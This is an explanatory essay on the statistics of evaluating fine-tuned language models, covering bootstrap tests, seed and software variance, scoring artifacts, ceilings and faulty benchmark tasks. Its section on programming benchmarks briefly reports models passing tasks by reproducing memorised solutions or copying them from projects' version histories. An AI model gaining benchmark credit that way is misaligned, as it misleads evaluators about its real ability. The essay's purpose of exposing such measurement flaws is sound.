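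The exact number of discordant tasks hardly affects the conclusion, because the standard error would still be 4.0 points with the fewest that the base models' pass rates allow. The independence assumption matters more, since all four models answered the same tasks and a base model may respond to a procedure much as its fine-tuned version does. But such correlations would have to remove more than four-fifths of the variance for the rise to be significant. Checking Strozzi's released logs would settle the question.

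Marks from a second AI judge, GPT-5.4, give the claim more support. They put the lifts at 1.5 and 10.5 points, a rise of 9.0. Under the same assumptions, that rise is about 1.6 standard errors, which is roughly at the threshold for significance in a one-sided test and below it in a two-sided test. The lift rose under both judges, but their estimates of the rise differ by more than Opus's entire estimate.

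Strozzi also describes the lift as "roughly uniform" across his three models. This is an equivalence claim, but he gives no margin, and his data support it no better than they support a rise. They are weak evidence against the claim that fine-tuning contributes less at 4B.

### A one-point gain on 200 questions

The same uncertainty applies to much simpler comparisons. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested a small model on 200 GSM8K problems before and after on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives feedback on the smaller one's own answers. The score rose from 89.5% to 90.5%. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

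√(0.895 × 0.105 / 200 + 0.905 × 0.095 / 200) = 0.030,

or 3.0 points, so the gain is a third of a standard error. In the count of correct answers it is two problems. Even if those were the only two on which the models differed, an exact one-sided test would give p = 0.25.

Verma rightly calls the gain noise. He also makes the stronger claim that the training "did not meaningfully move" the score on a saturated benchmark. Another of his training runs on GSM8K levelled off at 94% to 95%, about five points above this model's score before training. The upper 95% bound on the gain is 5.9 points, so a method that raised the model to that level could still have produced the two extra correct answers he saw.

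## Variation that resampling tasks leaves out

Strozzi trained each model once. The random seed sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the training examples, so retraining the 2B model on the same 353 examples with a different seed would have produced a slightly different model and procedure gain. The bootstrap can't measure this difference because every resample reuses answers from the same trained model. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), another fine-tuning study, describes its intervals as conditional on the trained checkpoints (the saved models), with no allowance for the training seed. Strozzi's p-value of 0.191 also doesn't account for the seed.

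That is enough for a developer to decide whether to keep the procedures in the prompt of a model already in use, but not to show that procedures generally help fine-tuned 4B models less than fine-tuned 2B models.

Resampling tasks accounts for variation that is independent between tasks, including lucky guesses and random grading errors. It misses anything that shifts scores on many tasks together, such as a poor training run, a change of software or a scoring rule that favors one model's writing style.

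### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Suppose a consistent model always gets the same half of the questions right, while an erratic model has a 50% chance on every question. With one answer per question, their scores have the same standard error, but the consistent model's variance is all data noise and the erratic model's is all prediction noise. Averaging ten answers per question would cut the erratic model's variance to a tenth and leave the consistent model's unchanged.

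In Wang's full set of estimates for HumanEval, averaging alone helps about as much as pairing alone, and the two together help most.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

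Strozzi used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so nearly all the variance in his bootstrap is data noise. He didn't test whether the gains hold when the models sample their answers at random.

The training seed can also count as a source of prediction noise, but Wang points out that it violates the assumption that noise is independent across questions. Sampling noise affects each question separately, so it tends to average out over a benchmark. A training seed affects every question at once, so a model that happens to train badly may lose points throughout the benchmark.

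Wang checks for this by comparing models that differ only in their training seed. If seeds added nothing beyond question-by-question noise, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 level. More than 5% did on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Strozzi could run a similar check by training the 2B model several times and testing the copies against one another for shrinkage.

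### How much training runs differ

Published measurements for models fine-tuned with LoRA range from a fraction of a point to several points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes, then retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, again using greedy decoding. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

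Other studies found much less variation. Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest of Strozzi's three base models, with three seeds on each of five benchmarks, and the standard deviations were 0.8 to 1.6 points. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, so the figures may not apply to training on worked examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* repeated two fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B on harmful medical advice. A measure of good behaviour fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points in one pair of runs and by 1.2 and 2.3 points in the other.

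*AQLoRA* (2026), which tests a less resource-intensive form of LoRA, reports standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Three runs with the same seed varied almost as much as six runs with different seeds (0.24 points against 0.25), because the training software did not perform its calculations identically each time. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee that someone else can reproduce a model.

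These figures describe scores, and a gain can vary more or less than a score. If a run comes out equally worse with and without the procedure, the gain doesn't change. If it comes out worse only with the procedure, the gain falls by the full amount. Nobody has measured this for Strozzi's models, but the effect on his test is easy to calculate for assumed values. With one run per model, the variance between runs is added once for each model:

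Var(D) = variance from tasks + run variance of the 2B gain + run variance of the 4B gain.

| Assumed standard deviation of each gain between runs | Standard error of D | One-sided p-value, ignoring ties | Shrinkage detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.6 points | 0.17 | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 11.4 |
| 4.4 | 7.2 | 0.31 | 17.9 |

Variation of one point hardly matters, because the choice of tasks already causes so much uncertainty. With variation of 4.4 points, the test would probably miss even the complete loss of the 2B model's ten-point gain. If the assumed figure comes from retraining, the calculation slightly overstates the effect, because some of the difference between runs is isolated tasks changing from pass to fail, which the bootstrap already counts.

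Accounting for this variation can only make Strozzi's non-significant result less significant, so it is a bigger concern for the gains he found significant. He says the 4B model's p-value of 0.049 under the original scoring comes from one trial and only just cleared the threshold, and he suggests repeating the 2B and 4B training three to five times.

### Resampling runs as well as tasks

With several training runs per model, a two-level bootstrap can include both sources of error:

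1. Draw training runs with replacement from the 2B model's runs, and separately from the 4B model's.
2. Draw 200 tasks with replacement, and use the same tasks for every run drawn in step 1.
3. Average the procedure gain over the 2B runs and over the 4B runs, then subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and read off the p-value and interval as before.

With only one run per model, step 1 always picks the same run, so the method reduces to the ordinary bootstrap. To allow for tasks that share a skill, step 2 would draw whole skills, each with all its tasks, instead of individual tasks.

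Chudoba and colleagues draw seeds and then shared test examples in this way. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of training methods for AI agents, instead draws a fresh set of tasks within each run. This is less suitable when all the runs used the same tasks. It treats three attempts at one set of tasks as attempts at three different sets, so it understates the error from the choice of tasks.

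Pooling all the outcomes and resampling them as one list is worse, because variation between runs would almost disappear from the result. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance formula for this kind of data, which divides the variance between runs by the number of runs. With three runs of 200 tasks, a pooled bootstrap would divide that variance by 600 instead of three.

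Three runs can reveal a serious problem but are too few for a reliable interval. One resampling round in nine would draw the same run three times, and the resampled variance between runs would be a third too small on average. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points but calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. They would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

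*AQLoRA* shows that three runs per method can give a misleading comparison of variance. One method's scores appeared to vary far more than the other's, with a variance ratio of 71 (p = 0.03), but the ratio fell to 1.9 with a fourth run of each and to 1.2 with six.

Formal tests are still limited with four runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that four runs allow only 256 ordered resamples. A two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each result, gives p = 0.125 even if all four runs favour the same method. With three runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

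*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, adds the sample variance between its three runs, divided by three, to the bootstrap variance instead of resampling the runs. It then builds the interval from a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variance between runs. The 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to either side, compared with the usual 1.96.

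The study adds a variance term for each of the two conditions being compared and adjusts the degrees of freedom according to how much of the total variance comes from the runs. If Strozzi trained each model three times and each gain varied by two points between runs, the standard error of D would be about 4.0 points with 139 degrees of freedom, so the usual critical value of 1.96 would be nearly right. If the gains varied by 4.4 points, the standard error would be about 5.1 points with 16 degrees of freedom. Three runs of each model would therefore be worthwhile, but they could not make up for the shortage of tasks.

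### Differences in software

Greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of additions, which can vary between runs, affects the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. They tested 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (how many questions the system handles at once). For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation of the scores was at most two points on each of the three benchmarks in the main comparison. For one reasoning model, it was 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.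 The variation almost disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

Changing the inference engine, the program that generates a model's answers, can have a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical models in several engines with the same prompts, numerical precision and hardware.

| GSM8K score | Hugging Face transformers | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
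| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23% | 74.30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83% | 90.75% |

Changing the engine lowered Llama's score by almost ten points and Qwen's by almost nothing. Testing each model in a different engine could therefore create a difference between their scores or hide one, and adding more questions wouldn't fix this. Pape and colleagues checked more than 35,000 machine learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

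The same two programs caused the mismatch that misled Strozzi about the 0.8B model. He had first tested the base model in Ollama and the fine-tuned model in Hugging Face transformers.

| 0.8B base model, original scoring | Without procedure | With procedure | Procedure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 51.0% | 56.5% | +5.5 points |
| Hugging Face transformers | 62.5% | 51.0% | −11.5 points |

The software change raised one pass rate and lowered the other, which changed the gain by 17 points. That is almost five times the shrinkage that Strozzi later tested. The two programs compressed the model's weights, formatted the prompt and generated text differently, and he doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

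This mismatch doesn't affect D, because both fine-tuned models ran in Hugging Face transformers. A smaller mismatch remains in the comparisons with the base models, because Strozzi allowed the base models up to 2,048 tokens per answer and the fine-tuned models only 1,024. If the shorter limit cut off any answers, it would have made fine-tuning look less useful than it was.

The same software can give different results on different machines. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances. The study therefore ran base and fine-tuned models side by side where it could, and warned against treating differences of that size as real when the models had run on different instances. It also sampled every model twice and compared the two sets of answers, which should differ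 only by chance. On its main measure, the 95% interval excluded zero for two of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

### The scoring rule that missed correct answers

Strozzi's original scoring program graded 167 of the 200 tasks by looking for a line that began "ANSWER:". Opus graded the other 33, which asked for free-form answers. The program could miss a correct answer that followed "Final Answer" or appeared in an ordinary sentence.

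The missing line can't fully explain why the 4B base model scored 0 out of 200 under both prompts, because the rule didn't apply to the 33 free-form tasks. Strozzi did find correct reasoning when he spot-checked the model's answers. But he generated new answers from the base models before Opus marked every task, so the 4B model's rise to about 85% may not be due only to the change of marker.

For the fine-tuned models and Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus marked the existing answers again, which isolates the effect of the scoring.

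| Change when Opus marked every answer | Without procedure | With procedure | Procedure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, fine-tuned | +7.5 points | +12.0 | +4.5 |
| 2B, fine-tuned | +6.5 | +9.0 | +2.5 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | +8.5 | +10.5 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +17.0 | +18.5 | +1.5 |

Every score rose under Opus's marking, and Haiku's rose most because nobody had trained it to write the line the original rule required. When both models had the procedure, the fine-tuned 2B model appeared to beat Haiku by 82.5% to 80.0% under the original rule, but Haiku led by 98.5% to 91.5% under Opus's marking.

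The program also missed more correct answers when the prompt included the procedure, because the models tended to put their conclusions in the middle of the steps. It therefore understated the procedure gain of all four models.

A simple formula shows how such a rule can distort a comparison of gains. Let *p* be a model's true pass rate and *f* the share of its correct answers that the program recognizes, with the subscript 1 for results with the procedure and 0 for results without it. If the program never passes a wrong answer, then

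measured gain = *p*₁*f*₁ − *p*₀*f*₀.

Suppose the procedure raises the true pass rate from 80% to 90% on both an older and a newer model. The program recognizes 90% of the older model's correct answers with or without the procedure, so the measured gain is 81 − 72 = 9 points. The newer model writes longer answers when it follows the procedure. The program recognizes 95% of its correct answers without the procedure but only 85% with it, so the measured gain is 76.5 − 76 = 0.5 points. The gain seems to have almost vanished, although the procedure helps both models equally.

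The rule can also hide a real decline. Suppose the older model's true pass rate still rises from 80% to 90%, but the program recognizes all of its correct answers without the procedure and only 95% of them with it. The measured gain is then 5.5 points. If the newer model's true pass rate rises from 85% to 90% and the program recognizes all of its correct answers in both cases, its measured gain is 5.0 points. The measured gain therefore shrinks by half a point between the two models, although the true gain shrinks by five points.

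In an extreme case that Chudoba and colleagues recorded on GSM8K, their strict rule accepted only a number after "Answer:", while a lenient one took the last number anywhere in the response.

| GSM8K score | Strict, before LoRA | Strict, after | Gain | Lenient, before LoRA | Lenient, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 21.0% | 60.5% | 39.5 points | 63.5% | 64.5% | 1.0 point |
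| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.6 | 56.0% | 56.7% | 0.7 |

Under strict scoring, LoRA raised the LFM2 model's score by 38.9 points more than the Qwen model's. Under lenient scoring, the difference was only 0.3 points. Before training, LFM2 wrote a readable answer line in 30.4% of its responses and Qwen did in 87.8%, and most of what LFM2 learned was the format. If newer models follow format instructions better than older ones, strict scoring will make fine-tuning look less useful with each generation, even if its effect on reasoning stays the same. Lenient scoring can also mislead, because it can credit a number from the middle of a calculation.

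This problem had little effect on Strozzi's test because the rule understated the two relevant gains by similar amounts, 2.5 points for the 2B model and 2.0 for the 4B model. Correcting the marks raised D only from 3.0 to 3.5 points.

A strict format can also make training runs look less consistent. In the three Greek runs, the share of responses without the requested answer line was 10%, 41% and 3%. The run with 41% scored almost eight points below the others.

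### Checking the marks with a second judge

Marking every answer with Opus removed the dependence on one line of text, but Opus had also written the tasks, the procedures and the training solutions. Strozzi used the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to check for bias in the marking. The judges' agreement ranged from 93.25% of answers for the 4B base model to all 400 answers for the fine-tuned 2B model. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was at least 0.754.

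| In percentage points | Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure gain, 2B base | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Procedure gain, 2B fine-tuned | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Procedure gain, 4B base | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Procedure gain, 4B fine-tuned | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Lift, 2B | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Lift, 4B | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Shrinkage, D | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The judges give nearly the same D because they disagree very little about the fine-tuned models. The lift is less robust to the choice of judge. For the 2B base model, GPT-5.4 passed four more answers with the procedure and one fewer without it, and this net change of five answers out of 400 removed more than half of the 2B lift. A lift of four points is only eight tasks, so high overall agreement between the judges is weak evidence that the lift is reliable.

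Random disagreement between judges adds little noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an AI classifier labelled the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Consistent bias is harder to detect, but it cancels when it affects both sides of a comparison equally. The second judge, GPT-5.4, can't test for bias in the tasks and training examples, because it marked answers to questions that Opus had written.

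## Ceilings and the measurement of headroom

Strozzi's fine-tuned 4B model failed 16 of the 200 tasks under Opus's marking without the procedure in its prompt. Adding the procedure could therefore raise its score by at most 16 tasks, or 8.0 points. The fine-tuned 2B model had gained 20 tasks, or 10.0 points, so the 4B model's smaller gain would have counted as shrinkage even if it had reached a perfect score.

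The observed shrinkage was seven tasks. Four of them are the difference between the 20 tasks the 2B model gained and the 16 the 4B model had left to gain. The other three are tasks the 4B model failed even with the procedure. In general,

smallest possible D = older model's gain − (ceiling − newer model's score without the method).

With a ceiling of 100%, the smallest possible D is 10.0 − 8.0 = 2.0 points. If the three remaining tasks are faulty and no correct answer could pass them, the ceiling is 98.5% and the smallest possible D is 3.5 points, which is the value Strozzi observed.

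By the earlier hand calculation, a perfect score would have raised the one-sided p-value only from 0.17 to about 0.29. On a large enough benchmark with the same scores, the test would show significant shrinkage however well the procedure worked on the 4B model. That result would add little to what the 92% starting score had already shown.

The ceiling forces the 4B model's gain to be smaller than the 2B model's only on these 200 tasks. The 95% interval for the 4B model's true pass rate without the procedure is about 87% to 95%, and the 2B model's true gain could be as low as four points. On a fresh set of tasks, the 4B model might have enough room to gain as much as the 2B model.

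### The same results on other scales

Percentage points are one way to measure a gain. Another is the share of failures that the method removes:

share of failures removed = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the pass rate without the method and *p*₁ the pass rate with it. A third is the change in log-odds. The odds are the number of passes per failure, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. At 92%, the 4B model passes 11.5 tasks for each one it fails. At 98.5%, it passes almost 66.

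| Under Opus's marking | 2B, fine-tuned | 4B, fine-tuned | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without procedure | 81.5% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Pass rate with procedure | 91.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Procedure gain | 10.0 points | 6.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Share of failures removed | 54% | 81% | 67% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.13 |

The gain shrinks by a third in percentage points from the 2B model to the 4B model, but nearly doubles in log-odds. Both 2B scores are below both 4B scores, so the comparison depends entirely on how much a point near 95% is worth relative to a point near 87%. If it is worth more than about one and a half times as much, the procedure helped the 4B model more.

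Some shrinkage in percentage points is to be expected near the top even if a method works equally well everywhere on another scale.

| Score without the method | Gain if it removes half of all failures | Gain if it raises the log-odds by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The growth on the other two scales is no more certain than the shrinkage. Assuming the two models' results are independent, the 27-point rise in the share of failures removed has a standard error of about 16 points, and the 0.85 rise in the change in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.64. Both 95% intervals include zero. These figures are rough because the 4B model failed only three tasks with the procedure.

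The reversal also depends on who marked the answers. Under the original scoring, the gain shrank on all three scales. The share of failures removed fell slightly, from 30% to 27%, and the change in log-odds fell from 0.45 to 0.37.

Log-odds are especially sensitive to small changes in score near 100%. The second judge, GPT-5.4, passed one fewer of the 4B model's answers with the procedure, and this difference lowers the change in log-odds from 1.74 to 1.45. A perfect score would make the change infinite, and about 5% of bootstrap samples of the 4B model's results would have a perfect score. A common remedy is to add half a task to each count of passes and failures, which gives changes of 0.88 for the 2B model and 1.62 for the 4B model.

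### Interactions that depend on the scale

Psychologists faced this problem long before language model benchmarks existed. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in the second condition. This does not necessarily mean that forgetting is faster there, because the probability is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the exact relationship between the two.

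Loftus drew four possible rising curves for that relationship. For the same data, forgetting really is faster in the second condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower in the second condition under the fourth.

If a more skilled model always has a higher pass rate, then a higher pass rate is evidence of more skill, but equal differences in pass rate need not reflect equal differences in skill.

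Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale would eliminate it. An interaction is nonremovable if the effect changes direction, as when a method helps one model and harms another. Strozzi's shrinkage is removable because the procedure helped both fine-tuned models.

They also describe a borderline group, in which one of the effects appears to be zero. These interactions are nonremovable in theory, but only if the effect really is zero, which a non-significant test cannot establish. The problem is worst near a ceiling, where tests have very little power. A researcher who finds a significant gain on an older model and no significant gain on a newer one that scores 99% therefore hasn't shown that the interaction is nonremovable.

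Researchers rarely consider whether an interaction is removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. Of the 100 people they surveyed, mostly psychology students and professors, only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, go further and argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. In Strozzi's comparison, on average, the procedure adds 8.25 points and the 4B model scores 8.75 points higher than the 2B model. The interaction is the smallest effect, at 3.5 points, so it is uninterpretable under their rule.

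Near a ceiling, each improvement in skill probably adds less to the score than the one before. Loftus shows that with this kind of curve, a pattern is ambiguous only if the gap narrows towards the high scores. If the gap stays the same or widens there, the effect on the underlying skill must be growing.

The gain Strozzi measured from adding the procedure to the prompt shrinks near the top of the scale, so its direction is ambiguous. The fine-tuning result is clearer. With the procedure in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the 2B model from 81.5% to 91.5% (10 points) and the 4B model from 84.0% to 98.5% (14.5 points). Because the 4B model started higher and still rose further, its gain is larger on any scale where a point near the top counts for at least as much as one lower down, though sampling error could still explain the difference.

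The result for the 4B model alone depends even less on the choice of scale. The procedure lowered the model's score by 1.0 point before fine-tuning and raised it by 6.5 points afterwards, and any scale that keeps scores in the same order would preserve that reversal. But the 1.0-point loss amounts to only two tasks, so the true effect before fine-tuning may have been zero or slightly positive, which makes this at best a borderline case of a reversal.

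### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on how someone will use the result. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 separate tasks a month, and each correct answer is worth the same amount. The procedure would add 1,000 correct answers with the 2B model and 650 with the 4B model. Percentage points are then the right measure, and the company should be willing to pay less for the longer prompt on the 4B model.

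Now suppose that each job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent and as difficult as the benchmark tasks, the procedure raises the 2B model's success rate on whole jobs by 15 points, from 2% to 17%, and the 4B model's by 55 points, from 19% to 74%. For this company, the last few failures matter most, and the share of failures removed is a better guide than the raw gain on the benchmark.

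Education researchers use the share of failures removed under another name. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who took a test of mechanics before and after the course. He divided each course's average gain by the largest gain it could have made, and called the result the average normalized gain:

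⟨*g*⟩ = (% after − % before) / (100 − % before).

Courses that relied mainly on lectures had an average normalized gain of 0.23, and those in which students discussed problems and received immediate feedback averaged 0.48.

Hake used the normalized gain partly for an empirical reason. Across the 62 courses, the raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting score, so classes that started with higher scores tended to gain fewer points. The normalized gain had a correlation of only +0.02 with the starting score, so he could use it to compare courses whose students began with very different knowledge.

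This may not hold for language models. The physics classes started with scores between 18% and 71%, well below the 92% of Strozzi's 4B model, and none reached a normalized gain of 0.7. To justify using the same measure for a benchmark, researchers would have to apply one method to many more models than Strozzi's four and check that the share of failures removed does not depend on the starting score.

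The normalized gain also weights improvements and declines unequally. A rise from 80% to 90% counts as +50% because it halves the failures, while a fall from 90% to 80% counts as −100% because it doubles them. This makes the measure awkward for comparisons in which the procedure sometimes lowers scores.

Log-odds treat gains and losses symmetrically. They suit a model of testing in which each task has a difficulty, each AI model has an ability, and the log-odds of a pass equal the ability minus the difficulty. Under this model, a method that adds the same amount of ability to two AI models raises their log-odds on any task by the same amount. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, this holds only approximately for the overall pass rate.

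An analyst who tries all three scales and reports the one with the clearest result has three chances of finding an effect. The plan should therefore specify the scale, along with the direction of the test and the threshold. Percentage points are the natural choice for testing whether the benchmark has run out of headroom, because headroom is measured in points, but they are a poor choice for testing whether the method has become less effective.

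### Skills with no room left

The remaining headroom is spread unevenly across skills, which the average does not show. Strozzi found that the fine-tuned 4B model already passed every task on 29 of the 40 skills without the procedure. On the 145 tasks for those skills, the procedure could only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

All 16 of the model's failures were on the other 11 skills, which have 55 tasks. It passed 71% of these tasks, leaving 29 points of headroom. The procedure added 14 passes, all of which must be among these 55 tasks. The 4B model's gain of 6.5 points is therefore an average of a large improvement on a quarter of the benchmark and almost none on the rest.

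Strozzi also checked whether the procedure helped most on the skills where the model scored lowest without it. The rank correlation between a skill's starting score and its gain was −0.23 across all 40 skills and −0.46 across the 11 with room to improve. Both correlations fit his explanation that the procedure helps where the model struggles, but neither is significant, and he treats them as qualitative evidence.

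Even a significant correlation would be hard to interpret, because a low starting value automatically makes the gain larger, as it does with the lift. A skill at 100% can't gain at all. Some negative correlation would therefore appear even if the procedure were equally likely to fix any failed task.

Dropping the 29 skills on which the 4B model scored perfectly and rerunning the test would create a different bias. The selection would depend on the 4B model's failures, not the 2B model's, so the remaining skills would include some where the 4B model was unlucky in the choice of tasks. It would be fairer to choose the harder skills with a third model, or with an earlier set of tasks, before testing either model.

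### A tie at 98.5%

Strozzi calls 98.5% the benchmark's effective ceiling because the fine-tuned 4B model and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 98.5%. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 197 out of 200 is about 95.7% to 99.5% by Wilson's formula, which remains reasonable near 100%.

The interval corresponds to between about one and nearly nine failures per 200 tasks, so one model could fail several times as often as the other on new tasks of the same kind. If the two models' failures are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores is about plus or minus 2.4 points. The tie does not show that the models are equally good. It also depends on the judge, since GPT-5.4 passed 196 of the 4B model's answers and 195 of Haiku's.

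Equal scores from two models are not much evidence of a ceiling either. If each model fails three tasks but they have no failures in common, a better model could pass all 200. If both fail the same three, those tasks may be faulty or just hard. Strozzi's logs would show which tasks they failed.

### Faulty tasks and the true ceiling

Because the ceiling is rarely known, researchers have started to check benchmarks task by task. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) had several leading models answer questions from 15 benchmarks, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

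Their table lists 26 bad questions and one wrong answer among 300 GSM8K problems, or 9%, although their text gives an error rate of 5%. They removed only two of 270 questions from MMLU's high-school mathematics section. In reading comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the examples. These are minimum figures, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the answer key.

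GSM8K's ceiling is above 91%, even though 9% of its questions are faulty. The leading models of the time scored around 95%, so they must have passed some of the faulty questions. A model can read an ambiguous question as its writer intended, or arrive at the expected answer despite a contradiction.

Some of the remaining failures were real model errors. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, none of the models Vendrow and colleagues tested in early 2025 reached 100%. Several failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which requires working out whether the pen or the coffee ended up full of ink. Researchers who dismissed the last 5% as benchmark errors would have missed these mistakes.

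Programming benchmarks have more serious problems, because hidden tests decide whether a solution passes. When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of those. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

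That percentage applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could legitimately solve those 82 and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% would then have less than three points of headroom instead of 19. Any faults in the 362 tasks outside the audit could lower the ceiling further.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In one case, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the task description didn't require but that it remembered from the software's release history. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. This contamination raises scores without any improvement in programming skill, so a model can score above the ceiling for solutions that don't rely on memorized material.

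SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, shows this more clearly. The best model passed 587 of its 731 public tasks (80.3%). In OpenAI's later audit, a pipeline of AI agents and researchers judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The first count leaves 531 sound tasks and the second leaves 482, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and at least 105 by the second.

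Some of these passes probably came from lax tests. The engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

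An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That would put the ceiling for honest solutions between 76% and 85%, so the top score of 80.3% could be above or below it. To calculate headroom, an auditor has to record both the share of broken tasks and whether each fault makes correct solutions fail or incorrect ones pass.

Strozzi's benchmark, whose tasks Opus wrote, has had no comparable audit. The score of 197 means at most three tasks are impossible to pass. The answer key could still contain wrong answers, because the fine-tuned models learned from Opus's solutions and could have learned to make the same mistakes.

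Faulty tasks affect the three scales differently. Suppose every model fails 5% of a benchmark's tasks because they are faulty, and a method halves the failures on the sound tasks. It raises an older model's score on the sound tasks from 60% to 80% and a newer model's from 90% to 95%. On the full benchmark, the older model's score rises from 57% to 76%, and the newer model's from 85.5% to 90.25%.

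The faulty tasks reduce both percentage-point gains by a twentieth, which hardly matters. But the measured share of failures removed is 44% for the older model and 33% for the newer one, although the true share is 50% for both. The closer a model is to the ceiling, the larger the share of its failures that come from faulty tasks, which no method can fix. A normalized gain can therefore fall from one model to the next even when the true share of failures removed stays the same, unless the formula uses the true ceiling in place of 100%.

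Even a benchmark with no errors can have a ceiling below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the desired output that the input can resolve. This share is 100% for a complete formal proof problem and lower for creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good. Since the ceiling measures information, a reliability ceiling of 80% does not mean a maximum pass rate of 80%.

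In Majumdar's theory, additional context can raise the ceiling by supplying information missing from the original prompt. A written procedure might do this if it explains how the marker wants an ambiguous question answered. The ceiling would then be higher with the procedure than without it, and part of the procedure gain would come from a clearer question instead of better reasoning. This is more likely on Strozzi's interpretive tasks than on the formal logic tasks.

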